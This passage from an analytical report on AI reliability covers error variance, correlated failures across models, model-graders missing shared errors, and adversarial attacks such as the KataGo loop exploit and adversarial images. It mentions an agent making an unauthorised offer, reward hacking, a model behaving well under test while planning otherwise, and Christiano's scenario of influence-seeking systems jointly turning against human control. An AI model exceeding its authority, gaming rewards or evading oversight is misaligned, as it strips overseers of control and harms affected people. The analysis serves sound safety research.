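The researchers made an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Their tasks had well-defined correct answers, so there was little difference between what training rewarded and what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently, and most of its error would then be bias. The researchers therefore recommend more work on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

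### The dispute over the Hot Mess results

Critics pointed out that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. If a model's bias falls by 99% and its variance by 90%, its error-incoherence rises even though it errs much less. One of the researchers replied that the measure was meant to describe the kind of errors that remain, however many there are. He argued that a model whose remaining errors are mostly variance is less dangerous, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from one copy or moment to the next. The team also revised its wording to make clear that "error-incoherence" describes only a model's errors, not its behaviour as a whole.

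That reply is reasonable for harms that need sustained effort, such as a long attempt to evade human control, but it is less reassuring when a single action can do the damage. In the television example, the advertiser received an unauthorised offer whether or not the agent would have made it again.

Another objection is that models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link with length. Hägele and colleagues anticipated this and compared, for each question, the runs in which a model reasoned for longer than its median with the runs in which it reasoned for less. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was similar. Differences between questions therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and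 several that a long argument can support. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the question, whichever model answered it. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but Sonnet 4. This result also makes a simple causal link less likely.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, challenged the measure itself. In the experiments on model size, each answer was a single letter. The geometric mean of many such answers gives almost all the probability to the most common letter. If that letter is correct, the bias is close to zero and the formula attributes the whole error to variance. For a single question, error-incoherence is then roughly

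(answers that differ from the model's most common answer) / (answers that are wrong)

Graham and colleagues tested this on made-up answers with the original team's code. A model that was right 8 times out of 9 scored the maximum of 1.000, while a model that gave the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 scored 0.125. Both gave their usual answer equally often, so the measure does not capture how much a model's answers vary. It could still describe what happens when a model is wrong, since the first model's one error is unlikely to recur and the second model's errors usually will.

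The same ratio can be calculated for a whole set of questions, and it can rise simply because a model improves. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to 50 of them, and gets each of the others right eight times out of ten. Of its 600 wrong answers, 100 differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 0.17. A larger model always gets 40 of the first 50 questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to the other 10. It gets each of the remaining 50 right nine times out of ten. Of its 150 wrong answers, 50 differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 0.33. The score doubles even though the larger model departs from its usual answer half as often.

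Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are spread over more options
- how often two answers to the same question disagree
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. The same was true of the science questions. This is strong evidence against interpreting the results on size as a sign that larger models behave more erratically.

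The finding about length is better supported. In the programming experiment, tasks with more actions generally had more failed tests. By the formula (1 − m)(1 − ρ), more failures would lower error-incoherence if ρ stayed the same, but error-incoherence rose. The failures on longer tasks must therefore have been less likely to recur on the same tests.

Graham and colleagues note that a model's answers can vary not only because it is confused, but also because the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. In an earlier experiment they cite, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

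To rule out these causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another language model grouped the answers into positions that one speaker couldn't sincerely hold at the same time. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic each kept to one position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models with extra training on a narrow set of bad examples were much less consistent. One trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. The researchers chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, so the ordinary models' good results don't show that they are consistent on harder tasks.

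The argument is weakest where it infers wrong goals from test answers. A small model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong has high bias, but probably because it lacks knowledge, not because it has a different goal. A model that behaved well during tests while planning to act differently later would not increase bias or variance until it acted. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals.

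In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) accepts that answers vary more on complex tasks but argues that organisations should not base their safety priorities on this. She worries about a model whose answers stay consistent and pass the usual checks while drifting further from the truth, for instance after a series of updates. Kinne has founded a venture to detect this kind of drift, so she has an interest in the problem. Her general point is sound, because repeated runs at one moment cannot reveal a change over time. But a test with up-to-date correct answers would show this kind of consistent error as bias.

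### What repeated runs leave out

A few successful runs are weak evidence that an agent can do a task reliably. If an agent succeeds three times out of three, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten successes out of ten, it could be as high as 26%. The 50% of CoworkerBench tasks that the best agent solved every time probably include some that it would fail on a fourth or fifth attempt.

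Repeating one wording also leaves other wordings untested. An agent might always succeed when a customer writes "cancel my subscription" and fail when another writes "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues had each instruction rephrased five times without changing its meaning, and found that many models did worse on the new versions, though the size of the effect varied greatly. Most models coped better with deliberate technical faults, such as tools that returned errors. Graham and colleagues found that rewording made little difference on simple factual questions. They asked 20 questions in three ways each, for example with a promise of a tip or with a threat, and every ordinary model kept to one position on at least 17.

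The 16% of tasks that the best CoworkerBench agent never solved might share a feature or be unrelated, and even an exact p(x) for every task would not show which. To look for patterns, Barres and colleagues classified the individual requirements within the tasks. On average, the eleven models met 92.8% of the purely technical requirements, such as getting a figure right. They met 69.7% of those that depended on the agent's relationship to other people, such as whose approval it needed. Within that group, they met only 61.3% of the requirements that called for discretion and fairness. A common failure was to hint at a secret while refusing to reveal it.

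Errors can thus vary from run to run and still be concentrated in a describable kind of situation, as with the train drivers who pass red signals. More reasoning led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back. The models also differed in how well they kept confidences, and their failure rates on one half of the tasks predicted their rates on the other half fairly well (reliability 0.74, where 1 is perfect). That result rests on 36 requirements in 27 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with the grading model less often on these than on the rest.

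## Comparisons across systems: do models and people fail on the same cases?

When a system tends to repeat its failures, running it again is a poor check, so people check its output against a different system or a person. For example, a hospital could have two programs read every X-ray and send a radiologist any image on which they disagree. This catches an error only if the other program doesn't make the same one. If both miss a rare disease in the same image, they agree, and the radiologist never sees it.

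### Programs that failed together

Running several separately written versions of a program is based on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and checked the results against a carefully tested reference program.

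Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the programs failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 126 cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities failed on the same cases, so shared teachers don't explain the overlap. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. One program failed on 231 cases because of this mistake. Another failed on 37, and the first program failed on all of those too. The four programs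 with the cosine mistake, however, failed together on only eight cases, so a shared mistake doesn't always make programs fail on the same inputs.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, which is also the idea behind Eckhardt and Lee's formula. They limited their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment shows that multiplying failure rates can greatly exaggerate the benefit of a second program, not that a second program is useless. The question has come back because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. The AI-written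 programs that Ron and colleagues tested also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### A measure of shared errors

Counting how often two systems agree is misleading when both are accurate. Two programs that each read 95% of X-rays correctly must be right or wrong together on at least 90% of them, even if they never fail on the same image, as *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) explains. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure they called error consistency. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two accuracies, and let c_obs be the share of inputs on which both systems are right or both are wrong. If the errors were independent, that share would be

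c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 0 if the overlap is what the accuracies alone would produce, 1 if the systems always succeed and fail together, and negative if they tend to fail on different inputs. For the two X-ray programs, c_exp is 0.905. If half of each program's errors fall on the same images, c_obs is 0.95 and κ is about 0.47. When the two accuracies are equal, κ is the correlation between the systems' errors. For two runs of one system, κ equals ρ, so the same measure can be used to compare a second opinion from another system with a second attempt by the same one.

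### Image models and people

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers with human volunteers on pictures altered to be hard to recognise, for example by giving an object the texture of something else. On those pictures, two people had an average κ of 0.331, while ResNet-50, a standard network, had a κ of only 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had a similar κ with people, 0.066, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. On these results, a second network would have been a much worse check on the first than a person would.

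Differences in accuracy explain part of that gap, according to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025). In the experiment with silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and the networks 54%. By the formula above, two observers with those accuracies can't have a κ above 0.56, even if the better one fails only on cases that the worse one also gets wrong.

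Newer models resemble people more closely. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments. The ten human observers had an average κ of 0.489 with one another. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, reached that average κ. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human average. Pairs of observers ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so matching the human average is a loose standard.

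The gap is wider when the task is to answer questions about photographs. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 960 such questions to 20 models and 153 people. The highest κ between any model and the majority human answer was about 0.4. One person's κ with the majority of the others was 0.63 when people read the question first and looked at the photograph for as long as they liked, but 0.37 when they saw it for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. The human baseline therefore depends heavily on the test conditions.

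Kang and colleagues also found that people's errors were more clustered than the models' errors, contrary to the common view that AI errors cluster and human errors are random. Of the questions that people missed and strong models got right, 76% came from three test sets that made up only 30% of the total. Many of those questions depend on small details in large images, which people may have been unable to see in a small picture on a screen. The models' errors were spread over many more questions. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. For most of these questions, another strong model could have caught the error as well as a person could.

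### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each system gives. This matters when systems vote, because three different wrong answers are easier to outvote than three identical ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one from Hugging Face and the other Stanford's Helm.

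| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they shared neither. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy gave the same wrong answer 13 to 14 percentage points more often than two average models. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

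The random level is probably too low a baseline. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and may attract the more accurate models. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one draws 70% of the wrong answers while the others draw 15% each. Two otherwise unrelated models would then agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 53.5%, of the time when both were wrong. A mistake in the answer key would also raise agreement, since good models would choose the same answer and the key would mark it wrong. Tempting options would make the agreement less surprising, but the shared errors would make a vote among models just as unreliable.

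### The hiring simulation

Kim and colleagues also studied how shared errors might affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In each simulated market, every firm advertised the same job, used a model picked at random, and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). In the simulation, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have got none.

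The 0.3%, however, is the figure for firms that choose at random. Twenty firms that judged merit perfectly would all reject the same 75% of applicants. The 20% therefore mixes justified agreement with shared error, and Kim and colleagues accept that some of the exclusion may be appropriate. They tried to isolate the errors by rating 450 résumé-job pairs by hand and subtracting those ratings from the models' ratings. The differences correlated at about 0.65 between models. Even this figure may be too high, because any mistake in a human rating counts as an error for every model.

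The results changed when each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers. The firms then filled the same number of jobs whichever models they used. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. Firms did best when each used a recent, accurate model, even though those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did. So shared errors don't harm everyone in a market, but they may still be unfair to a person whom every firm rejects.

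### Forecasts and estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether models also share errors about the future. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.77 on average. This barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

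This comparison is unfair to the models. An event's unpredictable outcome adds the same error to everyone's forecast. Suppose two people forecast fair coin tosses, and each says 50%, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Neither is biased, but the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96. Human forecasters would have shared this kind of error on Spiro's 568 questions too, but the 0.1 to 0.3 comes from a 2014 paper, which is older than the questions.

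Spiro's published figures allow a rough correction. The Metaculus crowd had a mean squared error of 0.084, which we can treat as unavoidable. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.162 and an average covariance of about 0.125. Subtracting 0.084 from each leaves 0.078 and 0.041, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Some of that correlation may come from news that the crowd had seen and the models hadn't. The models probably do share errors, but much less than we would infer from the uncorrected correlation of 0.77. There is no comparable figure for people.

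*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on questions that don't involve future events. It compared 15 models' average errors on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Across questions, the correlation between models' errors was 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 by methods that give less weight to extreme questions. It was still 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed the general effect of a quantity's size. When they subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, so averaging many answers would remove only those remaining errors.

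Spiro also has some evidence that models err on the same topics as people. On questions that closed before the release of ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the probability of technology events by 0.250 on average, and the models by 0.249. The correlation between the crowd's and the models' biases across five topics was 0.87. However, five topics are very few, and the correlation was −0.28 for questions that closed after the release.

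### What voting can and can't fix

A vote among models cannot produce a correct answer that none of them gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). The best single model solved 83.6%, so even a perfect method of choosing between the models' answers could add only about 11 percentage points. Some of the 17 problems may have had wrong answer keys.

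Chen's best prediction from the correlations between pairs of models was 2.3%, less than half the true figure. The same pairwise correlations are compatible with very different outcomes for a larger group. Suppose three programs each fail on half of all inputs, and the failures of any two are independent. All three might fail together on a quarter of inputs, or on none.

Multiple-choice tests can hide these shared failures, because when dozens of models guess among a few options, at least one will usually be right. Chen took 79 multiple-choice science questions that at least one model had answered correctly and asked them again without the options. This time, no model correctly answered any of 10 of the questions.

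Weak models can also outvote a strong one. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On hard questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. When the models were about equally good, a vote among three of them was 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best model alone. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same one, so asking a different model was a better check than asking the same model again.

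### Models that check other models

AI companies increasingly use one language model to grade or monitor another. A grader without an answer key will tend to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using nine graders and 39 other models. As a grader, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that graders also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated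 more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They warn that people may come to rely on AI oversight just as models become more likely to miss the same errors. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so whether the trend has continued is uncertain.

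An obvious remedy is to choose a checker from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by having pairs of models judge whether claims were true. The share of false claims that both models accept is the product of their error rates plus the covariance of their errors, as in Littlewood and Miller's formula. If both models have error rate m and their errors have correlation r, this share is m² + rm(1 − m).

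Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is r = 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping r at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A more accurate checker can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

Gorbett and colleagues' experiments supported this. They read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They also cite a finding that nine leading models used as graders provided only about as much independent information as two separate votes. Picking models whose answers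 look different may not help either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that differences in the meaning of two models' outputs did not predict fewer shared failures once the researchers held capability and their own measure of diversity constant.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the same one. The method misses cases where the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and models trained to avoid contradictions would mostly make errors of that kind.

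### Many copies of one model

Using copies of a single model removes most of the protection that comes from using different systems. Suppose 10,000 companies use copies of one model to approve payments, and each copy breaks down on 1% of days. If the breakdowns are independent, about 100 companies have a problem on a typical day, and more than 150 almost never do. If every breakdown comes from something that reaches all the copies, such as a bad update, all 10,000 companies have a problem on one day in 100 and none do on the other 99. The average is 100 a day in both cases, but a banking system that can cope with 100 failures a day might not survive 10,000 at once.

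*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a much larger version of this danger. It imagines a world that depends on automated systems for most of its important work, where a war, cyberattack or natural disaster causes a few of them to fail. Those failures put the remaining systems in situations even less like their training, and they begin to fail too. Christiano also worried about systems that had learned to seek influence. Such systems have a reason to behave well while people can still correct individual failures. They lose that reason once a correlated failure would be too large for people to recover from, so they might all turn against human control at about the same time.

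The evidence on shared errors is mainly relevant to the first part of this argument. It suggests that buying systems from several developers would reduce the risk of a chain of failures by less than one would expect from the number of developers. It is of little use for assessing the second part, because wrong answers to exam questions don't show whether a model has lasting goals.

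## Adversarial tests: what an opponent can do with each kind of error

A system's average error rate depends on how often it receives each kind of input, and an opponent who chooses the inputs can change those frequencies. Suppose two companies use AI to screen invoices, and each program misses 1% of fakes. The first program is equally likely to miss any fake. The second misses all fakes in one currency, which make up 1% of all fakes, and catches the rest.

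Against the first program, a fraudster needs patience. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Each success takes 100 attempts on average, so getting 50 fake invoices paid takes about 5,000. Someone who sends random fakes to the second program also needs about 100 attempts for the first success. But if they then notice that the invoice got through because of its currency, every later fake in that currency will too, and 50 payments take about 150 attempts. They can also tell other fraudsters which currency to use.

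A company could protect the first program by blocking any supplier after ten rejected invoices. That would do little to protect the second program if the fraudster had already found the currency by testing another copy. The average error rate doesn't bound either threat. It limits the chance of success per attempt when errors are random, but not the number of attempts, and when errors are systematic it limits only how common the failing inputs are in ordinary use. A program that fails on one invoice in a billion will still fail every time for someone who knows which one. If p(x) lies between 0 and 1, an opponent can combine search and repetition by finding the input with the highest p(x) and submitting it repeatedly.

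### A weak player that beats the strongest Go program

The best-studied example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to play against KataGo, and it won more than 97% of the games.

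The attacking program repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for the likely reply to a move, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The attacker first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version. The new attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large group of stones in a loop and then capture the group.

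KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions before each move, but the new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. With 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker is so bad at Go that human amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its trick by studying its games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

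KataGo is still extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and building secure territory.

### What KataGo gets wrong

Whether a group of stones survives depends largely on its liberties, the empty points next to it, and its eyes, the empty spaces it encloses. A group with two eyes is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. KataGo's creator, David Wu, gave a likely explanation for the error on a Go forum (*Ars Technica article about go*). He thinks the network follows a group's stones in every direction, adding up eyes and liberties until it reaches the ends. Because a loop has no end, the network would count the same liberties several times and classify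 a doomed group as safe. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

Wu estimates that this shortcut works for more than 99.9% of data from natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. He calls his account an oversimplification, and the exact cause is still uncertain. But other Go programs share the weakness, which suggests that it comes from something in how people train them. The attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but human players have since used the loop trick to beat both programs and several others.

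### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with loops. The original attacker won steadily less often, and eventually lost all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against a repaired version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. The attacker still relied on a loop, but built it slightly differently.

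*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training. A new attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. KataGo would give away two stones when it needed to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position prohibited the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did much worse when KataGo examined more.

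The researchers also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained on, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They trained another attacker separately, with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the extra training gave some protection when KataGo had time to search.

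Their third attempt was to change the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and this might have explained why it misjudged large loops. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals, but it lost 78% of games to an attacker retrained against it.

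In these experiments, it was easy to stop a known attack but hard to stop new versions of it. The repair to KataGo probably worked well for ordinary players, but an opponent looks for whatever the repair missed. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Loops can differ in size, eyes, liberties and surrounding groups, and there are too many combinations to cover with examples, although people usually understand the idea after seeing a few.

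KataGo has also released its own transformer networks, which give significantly stronger analysis, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Stronger analysis doesn't show that they handle loops correctly, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also strong in ordinary play and still mishandled them.

### Images altered to fool a classifier

By 2014, researchers had found that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. They call such pictures adversarial examples. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the answer, then shift every pixel a little in the most harmful direction. For a picture x and a wrong answer t, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes

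L(x + δ, t)

as small as possible, where L is low when the classifier is confident in t, and no part of δ may exceed a limit ε. A common limit is 8/255, which means that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) noted that such changes could often reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing. People also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they have little time to look, but far less so than classifiers.

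Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these errors come from patterns that really do help to classify pictures but are easy to disturb. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let f(x) measure how strongly a pattern appears in picture x, with an average of zero over all pictures. The pattern is useful if

E[y × f(x)] > 0

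and it is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any useful pattern, whether or not it is robust.

Suppose a classifier tells dogs from cats by adding up the strengths of 100 faint patterns. Each pattern has an average strength of 0.1 in dogs and −0.1 in cats, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. One pattern alone gives the right answer 58% of the time, but the total is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who can shift every pattern by 0.2 in the wrong direction makes the total wrong about 98% of the time, even though each shift is less than half a standard deviation.

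Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea by building two kinds of training set. For the first, they altered pictures to keep only the patterns used by a classifier trained to resist attacks. A new classifier trained on these pictures in the ordinary way also resisted attacks fairly well. For the second, they changed each picture slightly so that a standard classifier mistook it for something else, then labelled it with the classifier's wrong answer. To a person, the pictures in this set look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled as a cat. Yet a new classifier trained on them did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the tiny changes must have contained information useful for real pictures.

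This also explains why attacks transfer. Models that learn from similar data tend to pick up the same fragile patterns, so a change calculated for one model often fools another. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on their own model without access to the target. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show that every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some are blind spots of one set of weights, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are as useful as ordinary image features.

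In either case, the altered pictures don't form a category a person could recognise, so an audit of which kinds of images fail would miss them.

The main defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack with the 8/255 limit. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, 30 models averaged 73.12% on unaltered pictures and 46.69% under attack with a 4/255 limit.

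Protection also made the models less accurate in ordinary use. Without an attack, the most robust model makes about 13 times as many errors on CIFAR-10 as the best unprotected model, which scores 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design, but when Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, the protected ones were still less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A company that chose its model by average accuracy alone would therefore tend to choose one that is easy to attack.

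Repeated attempts and discovered weaknesses both matter for the safeguards on language models. *Position* (2025) argues that robustness is even harder to define, achieve and measure for these models than for image classifiers.

### Whether such inputs matter outside the laboratory

Many people who build AI systems consider these attacks too contrived to worry about. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples, but the response was that the subject "looks futuristic". The objection is reasonable if the worry is about accidents, because a camera is very unlikely to produce a carefully calculated pattern by chance, and classifiers more often fail on unaltered images, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain.

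It is less convincing as a reason to ignore opponents. The Go attacker won using only legal moves. A couple of years before the attack, Wu had already found that several Go programs often misjudged loops, but this did little harm because loops are rare in ordinary games. The weakness became serious only when an opponent could produce a loop in almost every game.

The evidence on traffic signs is mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a larger test on four commercial car models. They designed stickers to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from the cars, using publicly available models because the cars' own software is secret. Of 30 combinations of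 sign, attack method, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers on these attacks.

One likely reason is that many cars remember a sign they have detected until they have passed it. To hide a sign, a sticker must therefore work every time the car could detect it. Suppose a sticker works 90% of the time and the car has 20 independent chances to see the sign. The probability that the sticker works all 20 times is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Memory makes fake signs more effective, because a single false detection is enough. If a fake sign fools the car 10% of the time, the repetition formula gives an 88% chance that it works at least once in 20 chances.

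The 6.67% average also hides a systematic error. In the two combinations of car and sign that worked, the attack succeeded every time. An attacker who knew these combinations would have no reason to try the other 28.

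## Audits by group: who bears the errors

An attacker searches for inputs on which a system fails, but some people supply them without meaning to. They can't change their face, accent or medical history between uses, so, like the home scanner users with the rare lung disease, they may get a wrong result every time while almost everyone else gets a right one.

An audit by group checks whether a system makes more errors for some groups than for others. The auditor runs the system on inputs from each group, under conditions as similar as possible, and compares the error rates. The result depends on which errors the auditor counts. A face recognition program can miss a true match, which might lock someone out of their own phone, or report a false one, which might make an innocent person a suspect. Two groups can have the same rate of one error and very different rates of the other.

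### The early audits

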